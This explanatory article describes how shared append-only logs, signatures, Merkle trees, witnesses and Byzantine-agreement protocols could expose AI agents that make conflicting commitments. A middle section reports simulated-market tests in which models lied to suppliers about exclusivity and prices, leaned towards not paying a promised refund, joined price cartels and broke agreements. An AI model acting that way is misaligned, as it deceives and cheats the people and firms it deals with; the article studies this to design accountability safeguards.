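# Shared append-only logs for detecting conflicting commitments by AI agents

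## Incompatible promises by AI agents and the idea of a shared log

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act on somebody's behalf, for example by sending email, placing orders or agreeing on a price. Companies have begun to let agents deal with suppliers and customers, who often use agents too. An agent that negotiates in many conversations at once can promise more than its owner can deliver. One possible remedy is a shared append-only log, a single record in which each agent files its signed promises and nobody can alter or remove an entry without others noticing. Somebody can then add up the promises to check for overcommitment.

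A company that rents out machine time might have an AI agent selling the 100 machine-hours it has free on Friday. On Tuesday the agent agrees in one chat to sell buyer A 70 hours, and an hour later it agrees in another chat to sell buyer B 60. It has now promised 130 hours, so at least one buyer will go short on Friday, and by then that buyer may have turned down another supplier or promised the output to its own customer. Neither buyer was careless, since each buyer's transcript shows only a clear offer and a clear acceptance. The agent doesn't need a bad motive either. Two copies of the same model, each handling one chat and sharing no memory, would produce the same result.

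If one firm ran the seller and both buyers, it would check a single calendar and the conflict would not arise. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, sorts deployments of agents by how they are governed. When one organisation governs every agent, it can control the whole system. When several organisations send agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, none of them can, and interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. On the open internet there may be no common rules. The conflict in the machine-hours example requires at least two organisations, and those organisations would have to agree on a shared log.

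### Promises, conflicts and equivocation

A promise, or commitment, is a statement by which an agent binds itself to do, deliver or refrain from something. The promisor makes the promise and the promisee receives it. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. In the example, the seller's agent is the promisor, A and B are the promisees, and the principal is the company with the machines, which will have to deal with two angry customers. Words such as "promise" and "lie" describe what an agent writes and what follows from it, and do not imply human-like understanding or intent. Reid and colleagues give the same warning about describing agents as able to "negotiate" and "collude".

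Promises conflict when, in some situation they cover, no course of action would keep them all. Comparing promises two at a time can miss a conflict that arises only from the whole set. Suppose the agent had sold 40 hours to each of three buyers. It could keep any two of those promises on Friday, but not all three, which would take 120 hours.

Detecting a conflict requires knowing the seller's capacity as well as its promises. A seller with 200 hours available on Friday could honour both "70 hours to A" and "60 hours to B". The promises are incompatible here because only 100 hours are available, and the seller is the only party sure to know that.

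Equivocation is narrower than conflict. An agent equivocates when it signs two different statements where the rules allow only one. If a log's rules require an agent to number its entries, and the agent signs two different entries as number 12, anyone who holds both can prove the fault without understanding what the entries promise. The seller in the example has oversold but not equivocated. It would equivocate if the rules permitted one capacity statement per day and, to hide the overselling, it signed one statement for A that Friday's capacity is 100 hours and another for B that it is 150.

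### Signatures and hashes

A digital signature links a text to the holder of a particular key. The agent's owner generates two keys, which are large, mathematically linked numbers, then keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. Software combines the private key with the text of a promise to produce the signature, a short string of characters. Anyone can then use the public key to check the signature against the text. If someone changes "70" to "71" in the text, the check fails. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes.

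Buyer A can therefore show the signed promise to a stranger, and the seller cannot plausibly claim that A made it up. The seller can still claim that a thief used the key or that the key was never its own, so someone has to vouch that the key belongs to the company. A signature also isn't evidence that the promised hours exist, and both promises in the example could have valid signatures.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a hash usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but moving a comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash. Two people with copies of a log of 10,000 entries can therefore check whether the copies agree by comparing 64 characters. Each new entry can also include the hash of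 what came before it, so that anyone who changes an old entry must also change every later one to keep the hashes consistent.

With these tools, the seller files a signed statement that it has 100 hours on Friday, then a signed promise of 70 to A. Before B's agent pays anything or turns away another supplier, it looks up the seller's entries for Friday, finds 30 hours left, and asks for 30 or goes elsewhere. If B's agent does not check, any other reader of the log can later add up the promised hours and publish the signed entries as proof that the seller overcommitted, though this helps the seller's next customer more than it helps B.

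### The comparison with double-spending

Digital money had the same problem earlier. A digital coin is data that can easily be copied, so its owner can sign the same coin over to both a baker and a butcher, and each shop sees one valid signature. Systems such as Bitcoin prevent this double-spending with a public ledger that puts payments in an order everybody accepts, so that only the first counts. The machine-hours case is similar because each signature is valid by itself and the conflict is visible only to someone who sees both. But checking a coin only requires finding out whether its owner has already spent it, while promises vary in content. The seller may properly promise the same machines to A and B if the hours fit, a buyer may release the seller from a promise, and a phrase like "priority access" may or may not clash with another customer's booking. A coin of this sort also exists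 only in the ledger, so refusing the second payment settles the matter, whereas the machines are physical, and removing B's entry from the log still leaves B without machine-hours on Friday.

### What agents have done in a simulated market

Much of the public evidence on how AI agents treat business partners, including whether they make promises they cannot keep, comes from Vending-Bench, a test by the San Francisco company Andon Labs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes the second version. A model receives $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers and negotiates with them by email, manages stock and sets prices, and its score is the bank balance at the end. According to the prompt, the model is "expected to do what it takes to maximize profits", which Anthropic considers an unusually direct invitation to single-minded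 optimisation. The second version also added adversarial suppliers, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary of the test by the research group Epoch AI. The whole test is simulated, so no real supplier or customer lost money.

Under these conditions Opus 4.6 set a record score, but Andon Labs reported that it lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. Claude World, a site that summarised the company's findings, quotes a message in which the model told a supplier it was "a loyal customer ordering 500+ units monthly exclusively from you". The message got it a 40% price cut, but it had ordered from the supplier's competitors and placed only one more order with that supplier. Anthropic reproduces the model's reasoning from a refund case, in which it had told a customer named Bonnie that she would get $3.50 back. The model went back and forth over whether to pay her,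 and at one point decided to say nothing because she would "probably give up".

In the Arena version of the test, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In July 2026, Andon Labs set Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes the set-up in full, in Ukrainian. The models wrote to each other under human names, and each knew the others were models but not which ones. They also had an address for "management", which acknowledged every complaint but never stepped in.

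All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to Reece (2026), citing TechCrunch. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, Сизов writes. Opus sent Sol an angry email and then matched the $2.14 price. Sol then complained to management and demanded a penalty because Opus had broken the agreement.

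Vending Times, a trade publication, reports 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi. A raw count like this depends on how many agreements each model struck in the first place, so it is a poor ranking of trustworthiness. Nor did the extra breaches win the contest. TechFeed, a Japanese aggregator, gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus and $3,200 for Kimi. (The $11,182 that some press accounts attach to the contest is Opus 5's average when playing alone, as the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes plain.)

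A trading partner could hardly have predicted this from the developer's own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published the same month, reports that the model was the company's most aligned to date on an automated audit of behaviour. That result may well be accurate for what the audit measured, but the audit did not cover a year of competition under an instruction to maximise profit.

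Conduct also changes between releases, in no consistent direction. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, while its successor Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. It told one that it was paying a competitor $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it also sold stock it had promised to pull from sale. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows deliberate invention. By that standard GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it had the highest solo score.

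### Which of these cases a log could have exposed

A log of promises suits some of these episodes much better than others. The table sorts them by kind, with the machine-hours example in the last row for comparison.

| What the agent did | Kind | What a log would need to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 invented a low price from its current supplier | False statement | That supplier's signed quotes |
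| Opus 4.6 claimed to buy from one supplier only | False statement | Its orders from other suppliers |
| Opus 4.6 told a customer that a refund would come, and leaned towards not paying | Broken promise, if no payment followed | The promise, and a record of payments |
| GPT-5.6 Sol agreed to a floor of $2.15 and sold at $2.14 | Broken promise | The agreement, and the prices on the machine |
| GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to pull | Broken promise | The promise, and a record of sales |
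| The seller's agent sold 130 of its 100 hours | Incompatible promises | Both promises, and the capacity |

For most of these rows, recording the promises alone is not enough, because detecting a broken promise means comparing it with what the agent did, and the log contains that action only if somebody records it. In the Arena, the other models found out about the $2.14 price without help. A log would have given them proof that Sol had agreed to $2.15, but management already had complaints and did nothing about them. Few people outside the simulation would want that agreement enforced, since it was price-fixing.

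The exclusivity case is the closest to what a log is good at detecting. The phrase "exclusively from you" is a false statement about the customer's habits rather than a promise. Had Opus 4.6 promised to buy only from that supplier, every later order with a competitor would have conflicted with that promise, because an order is itself a promise to take the goods and pay for them. A log that held both would have exposed the conflict when Opus 4.6 placed the order, before any goods moved. Anthropic writes of lies to "suppliers", in the plural, without quoting the messages. If two suppliers were each told that they were the only one, the two messages would directly contradict each other.

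None of the reported episodes is a clear case of an agent selling the same thing twice. In Vending-Bench, agents invented facts to get a better price and broke agreements when that was profitable, under a prompt that pushed them to do so. An agent like that would probably also oversell machine-hours if it stood to gain, but this is an inference from related misconduct in a simulation.

### Real deals without supervision

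The simulation does not show whether anyone would let agents make binding deals by themselves, but Anthropic has already done so on a small scale. For *Project Deal* (2026), the company recruited 69 employees in December 2025 and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Agents then listed the goods, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language. Once the market had opened, nobody could intervene, and the agents did not ask their principals for approval.

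The agents struck 186 deals, from more than 500 listed items, for a little over $4,000 in total. People then brought in the goods, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. One agent offered a day out with its principal's dog, another accepted, and the two humans and the dog later met. The participants were colleagues and volunteers, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. It also said that this is not how it thinks people should deploy agents in the real world. Project Deal is therefore evidence that unsupervised agents can bind people to real exchanges, but it provides little evidence of how honestly they would do so among strangers.

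The company ran the market four times in parallel, once for real and three times for study. In two of the runs, some participants were represented by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The same broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. People who don't notice a poor price in a deal they can inspect are unlikely to notice a promise that the other party's agent made to somebody else in a chat they never see.

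Each run of Project Deal took place in one Slack channel instead of in such private chats, and agents posted their listings, made their offers and closed their deals there. An agent about to bid for the bicycle could, at least in principle, find out that it was already gone. The channel served as a rough shared record of promises, although nobody had set it up for that purpose. Slack users can ordinarily edit their own messages, and administrators can delete them. Colleagues could accept these weaknesses, but two firms that distrust each other could not treat such a channel as proof of what an agent had agreed to.

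## How an append-only log records and exposes promises

Web browsers already depend on append-only logs, and proposals for agent logs borrow heavily from them. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a file signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, which ties the site's name to a public key. Any of the hundreds of authorities can issue a certificate for any site, so one careless or hacked authority can help an impostor pose as a bank. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities record their certificates in public logs, where the bank can find one it never requested. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the same mechanism could hold any kind of data, given rules about what to admit.

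### From signature to lookup

Software can only add promises up if they arrive in a fixed format. In the machine-hours example, the seller might first file a capacity statement, as its entry number 11, declaring 100 hours for Friday. Its two promises would then look like this:

| Field | Promise to A | Promise to B |
|---|---|---|
| Promisor | Seller's public key | Seller's public key |
| Promisee | A's public key | B's public key |
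| Resource | Machine-hours | Machine-hours |
| Quantity | 70 | 60 |
| Period | Friday | Friday |
| Conditions | None | None |
| Expiry | End of Friday | End of Friday |
| Sequence number | 12 | 13 |

The seller's agent signs the record for A and sends it to the log's operator. A's agent could submit it instead, just as anyone may submit a certificate to a certificate log. The operator's software verifies the signature, confirms that the key belongs to a registered participant and checks that number 12 follows number 11. Certificate logs have a similar entry rule to prevent floods of junk, but their operators do not judge whether an authority should have issued the certificate.

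The operator then returns a receipt, a signed and dated statement that it will add the entry within a fixed time. For certificates, the limit is typically 24 hours (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026, *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*). After adding the entry, the operator publishes a new checkpoint, a signed summary of the whole log at that moment. A's agent asks for a proof that the checkpoint covers its entry. A monitor, a party that reads all new entries and looks for conflicts, downloads the entry.

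Treitz and Künnemann found no major browser that checks inclusion itself, partly because requesting a proof would reveal to the log's operator which sites a user visits. Browsers rely on the receipt instead. A receipt shows only that the operator has promised to publish the entry, so a buyer's agent with money at stake has good reason to wait for the proof.

B's agent has a harder job than A's because it has to find everything the seller has promised for Friday, and a proof that one entry is in the log does not rule out others. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes this limit in a small service he built for looking up encryption keys by email address. His software can prove that a key is in the log, but not that it is the latest key for that address, so anyone who wants to be sure has to download the whole log. He expected a tool for proving complete answers to be ready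 by the end of 2026.

Sequence numbers largely solve B's problem of finding earlier promises. The promise to B is number 13, so B's agent can insist on seeing numbers 1 to 12 and will find the promise of 70 hours among them. To hide that entry, the seller would have to give B's promise the number 12 as well. That would be equivocation, and A and B could prove it by comparing their copies.

### The sum check and the capacity figure

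The simplest conflict check is an addition. Take all promises of one resource for one period that are still in force, with quantities q₁ to qₙ, and let C be the declared capacity. The promisor has overcommitted if

q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ > C.

For Friday, the sum is 70 + 60 = 130 and C is 100, so the seller has overcommitted by 30 hours. A monitor can run this check on every new entry.

The check has to cover every period for which somebody has made a promise. Suppose the 100 hours come from ten machines that are each free for ten hours, five before noon and five after. If A had 40 hours and B had 20, both on Friday morning, the total of 60 would fit within the day's 100 hours but exceed the morning's 50.

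The weakest part of the scheme is that the seller supplies the capacity figure. If the seller overstates its capacity as 150 hours, promises totaling 130 hours pass the check, and B still goes short on Friday. No log can prevent this. Emirdag (2026) states in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, a proposed format for records of agents' actions, that such a record is evidence of what somebody recorded and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the content is correct.

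A false declaration puts the seller in a worse position, because it has signed a specific number that will be hard to defend if it fails to deliver on Friday. Buyers could also ask for a second signature from someone who knows the machines, such as the data centre that houses them, though that party may be mistaken or bribed. A true figure can also go out of date. If four machines break down on Thursday, capacity falls to 60 and promises that fitted on Tuesday now conflict, even though the seller's agent did nothing wrong.

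### Merkle trees

A log may hold millions of entries, and a buyer's agent should not need all of them to verify one. Certificate logs avoid this with a Merkle tree, which combines the entries' hashes in pairs until one hash remains. Here is a tree for a log with four entries: the capacity statement (0), the promise to A (1), another company's promise (2) and the promise to B (3).

```
          root
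         /    \
        g      h
       / \    / \
      a   b  c   d
      |   |  |   |
      0   1  2   3
```

The letters a to d stand for the hashes of the four entries. The operator joins a and b and hashes the result to get g, does the same with c and d to get h, and hashes g and h together to get the root. The root goes into the checkpoint. Changing one character in any entry changes the root.

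An inclusion proof for the promise to A consists of two hashes, a and h. A's agent computes b from its own copy of the promise, combines a with b to get g, and combines g with h. If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, the promise is in the log. If the operator had changed "70" to "7" in the log, the altered entry would have a different b, and the operator could not feasibly find values of a and h that produce the published root from A's copy.

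A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose A's agent saved a checkpoint when the log had two entries and its root was g. Once the log has four entries, the operator sends h. The agent combines its saved g with h and compares the result with the new root. A match means that the first two entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. If the saved checkpoint had covered three entries, the proof would need three hashes (c, d and g), because the agent must rebuild the old root as well as the new one.

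Both proofs stay short as the log grows, since doubling the number of entries adds only one level to the tree. With n entries, an inclusion proof needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. Laurie and colleagues give a limit of one more hash for consistency proofs. One certificate log run by Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, closed with 144,660,325 entries. An inclusion proof for any of them takes at most 28 hashes, or 896 bytes.

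The same structure makes mistakes permanent. The network operator IPng retired a whole log in September 2025 and opened a replacement after a software bug put incorrect data into two entries, both at positions above four million.

### Split views and witnesses

All these proofs refer to a checkpoint, and a dishonest operator can sign checkpoints for different versions of the log. Suppose it colludes with the seller and shows A's agent a version that contains the promise of 70 hours, but shows B's agent a version without that promise, where B's own 60 hours are entry 12. Each version is a valid Merkle tree that only grows, so every proof succeeds and B's agent counts only 60 promised hours. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can evade their auditing this way, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

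Readers can expose a split view by comparing checkpoints, a practice known as gossip. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) explains that if two signed checkpoints cover the same number of entries but have different roots, anyone who receives both can confirm that the log is at fault. Checkpoints of different sizes require a consistency proof. A cheating operator cannot supply one, but its failure to respond is weaker evidence than two conflicting signed checkpoints.

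*CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that gossip for certificate logs has been proposed but never standardised or deployed. Witnesses are more practical. A witness countersigns a checkpoint after verifying that entries have only been added to the log since the last checkpoint it saw, so it stores only one checkpoint per log. Readers then reject any checkpoint without enough countersignatures. A witness does not inspect the entries, as Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* makes clear, so it would countersign a log full of oversold machine-hours. Monitors are responsible for finding those.

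The number of signatures a log should require depends on who the witnesses are. Valsorda requires two out of three for his keyserver. Any two pairs drawn from three witnesses share a member, so conflicting checkpoints can both reach the threshold only if at least one witness signs both, and a single dishonest witness could do so. One of the three witnesses belongs to Geomys, Valsorda's own organisation, which also runs the keyserver, and another is a development machine that Google says nobody should rely on. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but a log of commercial promises would need more margin. If it required three signatures out of four, any two sets of signers would share at least two witnesses, so one dishonest witness could not get conflicting checkpoints accepted.

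Public witnesses exist but are still at an early stage. The Witness Network keeps an open list of logs that participating witnesses pick up automatically, and Valsorda joined by submitting a few lines of configuration. In April 2026 Google listed witnesses for development and staging, and a production witness was still in preparation. Transparency.dev counted 15 small dedicated devices held by custodians, but one Google team is responsible for all of them, which limits their independence.

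In CTng, the design by Kong and colleagues, monitors compare checkpoints. Each monitor forwards the checkpoint it has received to the others and waits long enough for any conflicting one to reach it before adding its part of a joint signature. If up to f monitors may be corrupt, a checkpoint needs signatures from f + 1, so that at least one signer is honest. The design needs at least 2f + 1 monitors and messages that arrive within a known time. The prototype, with 32 monitors of which 8 could be faulty, handled more certificates than authorities currently issue worldwide. The work of comparing checkpoints is therefore probably not a serious obstacle for an agent log, although finding 32 organisations willing to take part might be.

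Comparing checkpoints misses a simpler fraud, in which the operator issues a receipt to A but leaves the entry out of every version of the log. All readers see the same log, so only someone who holds the receipt can notice the omission. In a formal analysis of the certificate system, Treitz and Künnemann found that auditing receipts against the log removes the need to trust the operator, while gossip does not. With agents, B therefore relies on A to check its receipt. If A never asks for the proof that its entry is in the log, B may see 100 free hours when there are 30.

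### Delay, and the comparison with a blockchain

Even with an honest operator, a promise is invisible in the log between the receipt and the next checkpoint. Suppose the log allows a delay of 24 hours. On Tuesday at 10:00 the seller promises 70 hours to A, and at 11:00 it promises 60 to B. Both buyers hold valid receipts, but B's lookup finds only the capacity statement. A monitor discovers the conflict on Wednesday, which leaves B two days to find another supplier. If the machine-hours had been for Tuesday afternoon, the discovery would have come too late to be useful except as evidence. A dishonest agent could also sell the same 70 hours to fifty buyers on Tuesday, collect their deposits and stop answering.

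A blockchain deals with this by refusing the second transaction. Each computer that fully checks Bitcoin payments keeps a list of unspent coins. When a payment arrives, the computer verifies the signature and looks for the coin in the list. If the coin is there, the computer accepts the payment and removes the coin from the list. A second payment of the same coin fails because the coin is no longer listed.

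The difficult part is agreeing on which payment came first, because thousands of computers hear of the two in different orders and none of them is in charge. Bitcoin settles this by having computers compete to add the next block of payments, and everyone follows the chain that took the most computing work to produce. A rival chain can still displace the newest blocks, so a careful shop waits for several more blocks before handing over the goods.

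A transparency log has one operator that decides the order of entries, so it needs no such contest. It accepts both promises and leaves readers to find the conflict. The operator could instead keep a running balance of the seller's hours and reject the promise to B. This would work for a countable resource with a declared capacity, and B would learn of the problem immediately. But the signed promise would still exist in B's chat, and the public record would lack the evidence of overselling. Recording the promise with a warning attached seems better.

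Buyers can get much of the protection of a blockchain from an ordinary log if they wait before relying on a promise. B's agent files its promise, waits for a witnessed checkpoint that includes it, and then adds up all the seller's promises up to and including its own. It pays only if the seller can meet the total. The log puts all entries in one order, so the buyer holding the later of two conflicting promises will see the earlier one. The wait can be short, since Valsorda's keyserver can publish a checkpoint every second and collecting the witnesses' signatures adds less than a second.

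### The 1.1.1.1 certificates

The log is useful only if somebody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without authorisation from the network company Cloudflare, to which that internet address belongs. Millions of devices use 1.1.1.1 to look up website addresses. Fina filed the certificates in public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them for more than eighteen months.

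Cloudflare reports in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that Fina said it had made an error entering addresses while testing its systems. Fina revoked the first certificate after 33 minutes and several others within minutes, but one from 24 May 2025 remained valid until 4 September. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed the matching private key, a way to intercept traffic, and victims whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft's software did by default, but Chrome, Android, and Apple's and Mozilla's software did not.

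Outsiders alerted Cloudflare to the certificates. Someone posted about them on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Over the next two days, Cloudflare received two reports through its own channel for security problems, but staff misrouted both. A message to a public mailing list on 3 September did reach the right staff, and Cloudflare declared an incident 69 minutes later. Fina revoked the last three certificates the next morning.

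Cloudflare was unusually well equipped to catch this because it runs certificate logs itself and alerts customers to suspicious certificates. It gave three reasons for its failure. Its alert system did not cover certificates for IP addresses. Its filtering was too weak for the number of certificates it handles, and staff could not keep up by hand. The alerts were also so noisy that it had left them off for some of its domains. Cloudflare called the eventual discovery lucky because Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs without breaking anything. Browsers refuse unlogged certificates, but most software that uses 1.1.1.1 does not.

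A log of promises would be easier to monitor than a certificate log in one respect. Only Cloudflare could say for certain whether it had authorised a certificate for 1.1.1.1, but any reader can add promises of 70 and 60 and compare the sum with a declared 100. There would probably be more noise, because agents can make so many small deals. A monitor that matches on names would also have a gap much like the one in Cloudflare's alerts. If the seller writes "machine-hours" in one promise and "compute time" in another, the monitor will not add them correctly. Valsorda met a mild form of this problem with email addresses, which he converts to lower case before logging because users are unlikely to watch for every variation.

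### Draft standards for agent logs

Several proposals for agent logs appeared in 2026 as internet drafts. These are working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft lapses after six months unless its author renews or replaces it. The three below are submissions by individuals, not adopted standards. None of them includes a way to check one promise against another.

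*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) proposes a log of agents' identities. The log must accept five kinds of event, such as the creation, suspension or revocation of an agent. The platform that governs the agent runs the log, and only that platform may sign and submit entries. Hood restricts submissions so that an agent cannot forge its own record. This arrangement would be awkward for promises, because the seller's agent could not file its own promise and A could not file the one it had received. Hood leaves the rules for witnesses to a later version. The May version lapsed on 27 November 2026.

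*The Agent Record* (2026) comes closer to the log described here. Each agent has its own append-only log, with receipts, Merkle proofs and checkpoints. The existing deployment serves more than 600 agents and makes a checkpoint every five minutes. One log per agent is enough to catch overselling, because both conflicting promises come from the same seller. Under the strict witness rules, for example, a countersignature from a witness seeing the log for the first time does not count as confirmation, because the operator may have just rewritten the log. Two outside reviews also found that the reference software sometimes checked a signature against a key supplied in the file being checked, so a forger could have passed by including their own key. The software records events and claims in order but does not compare their content.

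Emirdag's draft, which expired on 15 October 2026, is the only one of the three that explicitly covers contracts. An agent's operator must file a signed record whenever the agent creates, changes or ends a legal obligation. An independent custodian checks each record's format, signer and timing, checks that the sequence numbers have no gaps, and rejects records that fail. Evaluating content is outside the draft's scope. The format would also make it hard to add up commitments, because it requires only hashes of the agent's inputs and outputs and makes a readable summary optional. Without a summary, a monitor could see that the seller had made two deals on Tuesday but not that they totalled 130 hours.

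## Preventing conflicting statements in fault-tolerant systems

Numbered entries let A and B prove that the seller signed two different statements as number 12, but only once they have compared copies. Since about 1980, computer scientists have studied how to prevent two such statements from both taking effect, in groups of computers that do the same job and must agree even if some of them malfunction. They call a fault Byzantine if the faulty computer may do anything, including sending different data to different recipients. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that one computer sending inconsistent data can defeat any three-computer scheme that lacks signatures. Engineers had generally assumed that three computers were enough to cope with one faulty one, because the two good ones could outvote it.

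### Three generals and one traitor

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents the result as a story. A commander sends two lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, and one of the three may be a traitor. Loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he gave. Their messages are oral, so nobody can prove afterwards what anyone said.

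Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, and Lieutenant 2 tells him that the order was "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 hears the same words in both cases. He has to obey a loyal commander, and since he can't tell the cases apart, he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

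Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three reports he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports and only one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal and have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. In general, coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. If 3f were enough, three generals could each simulate f of them and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

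Three generals are enough if the commander signs his orders. The lieutenants can then show each other what they received, and his signature on two different orders exposes him. But this solution assumes that a general can tell when a message is missing, which requires a known limit on delays. The internet does not guarantee one.

Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012), in *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement*, describe equivocation as involving three parties, one who lies and two who hear different versions. If everyone hears every statement over a common channel, a liar cannot tell two parties different things, and a group of more than 2f members can tolerate f faulty ones. A shared log is meant to be such a channel, provided the operator shows every reader the same content.

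### Reliable broadcast

Reliable broadcast has much the same effect, using private messages and no trusted operator. *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) reproduces a protocol that Bracha published in 1984. The protocol needs at least 3f + 1 participants to tolerate up to f faulty ones.

1. The sender sends its statement to every participant.
2. Each participant sends everyone an "echo" of the first version it receives from the sender, and never echoes another.
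3. A participant that has matching echoes from (n + f + 1)/2 participants, rounded up, sends everyone a "ready" message for that statement. It also does so if it receives f + 1 ready messages for the statement.
4. A participant accepts the statement once it has n − f ready messages for it.

Suppose the participants are the seller, A, B and the data centre that houses the machines, and one may be faulty. A statement then needs three echoes, and a participant needs three ready messages to accept it. The seller tells A and the data centre that Friday's capacity is 100 hours, but tells B that it is 150. The 150 figure can get at most two echoes, one from B and one from the seller, so no honest participant will send a ready message for it.

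If the seller adds its own echo, the figure of 100 can collect three echoes. If A then accepts 100, at least two of the three ready messages A counted came from honest participants, who sent them to everyone. Those two messages make the remaining honest participant send one as well, so B eventually accepts 100 too, although the seller told it 150. If the seller withholds its echo, nobody accepts either figure, and B has no capacity statement to rely on.

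The quorum size, the number of participants that must back a statement, provides this protection. Two quorums of size q in a group of n share at least 2q − n members. With q = (n + f + 1)/2, they share at least f + 1 members, of whom at most f are faulty. At least one shared member is honest and echoes only one version, so two conflicting versions cannot both reach a quorum. The rule that three of four witnesses must sign a checkpoint relies on the same overlap.

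This is demanding for a marketplace. Everyone must know who the participants are, and each participant sends messages to all the others for every statement. With 100 firms, sharing one capacity figure could take about 20,000 messages.

### Hardware that does not reuse a number

Another approach builds the restriction into the sender's computer. *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) proposed a small trusted module, called A2M, that keeps a log inside an otherwise untrusted machine. Software can append a value, which receives the next number, and can look up existing values, but it cannot replace them. The module signs each answer and includes a fresh code supplied by the requester, so the machine's owner cannot pass off an old answer as current. A group of computers with these modules can work correctly as long as fewer than half are faulty, compared with fewer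 than a third without them. In one test, a networked file service ran about 4% slower with the modules than on a conventional fault-tolerant system.

*TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) reduced the module to little more than a counter and a key. When the owner sends a message, the device signs the message's hash together with the counter's old and new values. The counter never goes down, so once the device has signed a message as number 12, it cannot sign another with that number. The old value shows whether any numbers were skipped. If a message took the counter from 12 to 14, its signature proves that the device never signed a message as number 13.

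With such a device, B could be sure, without speaking to A, that the seller had signed only one number 13. B would still have to ask for number 12, because the device does not deliver messages. The seller might also own a second device with its own count, so the market would have to link each company to one device. Since the seller physically controls the device, buyers would also have to trust that the manufacturer made it tamper-proof.

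### Why numbering also needs signatures

Clement and colleagues proved that preventing equivocation is not enough to reduce the requirement from 3f + 1 participants to 2f + 1, although the A2M and TrInc papers had given the impression that it was. They define non-equivocation as a guarantee that if messages m and m′ from the same sender are both valid under number k, then m = m′. The reduction also requires transferable authentication, which means that a recipient can pass a message on and the next recipient can still verify who wrote it. Digital signatures provide this, but a code based on a secret that only the seller and A share does not, because A could also have made the code.

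Their results for reliable broadcast in a network with no limit on delays are as follows.

| Equivocation possible? | Authentication transferable? | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 3f + 1 |
| No | No | 3f + 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 3f + 1 |
| No | Yes | 2f + 1 |

Non-equivocation and signatures each fail alone, as the example of the seller, A and B shows. Suppose the seller cannot equivocate and tells everyone 100, but its message to B is late. A falsely reports that the seller said 150. A has not contradicted itself, and B cannot check the report. B also can't wait indefinitely for the seller's message, because the seller may have crashed. Now suppose messages are signed but the seller can equivocate, and it signs 100 for A and 150 for B. If messages between A and B are slow, each buyer may have to act before it sees the other's copy. *Vantage* (2026) presents a protocol that doesn't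 use signatures, so it requires at least 3f + 1 participants and uses quorums to prevent equivocation.

With both properties, Clement and colleagues could convert any protocol that tolerates crashes into one that tolerates Byzantine faults, without adding participants. Each message carries the sender's numbered history, including the signed messages the sender has received. The recipient reruns the sender's program on those inputs and checks that it produces the same message. Clement and colleagues acknowledge that rerunning everything makes this impractical.

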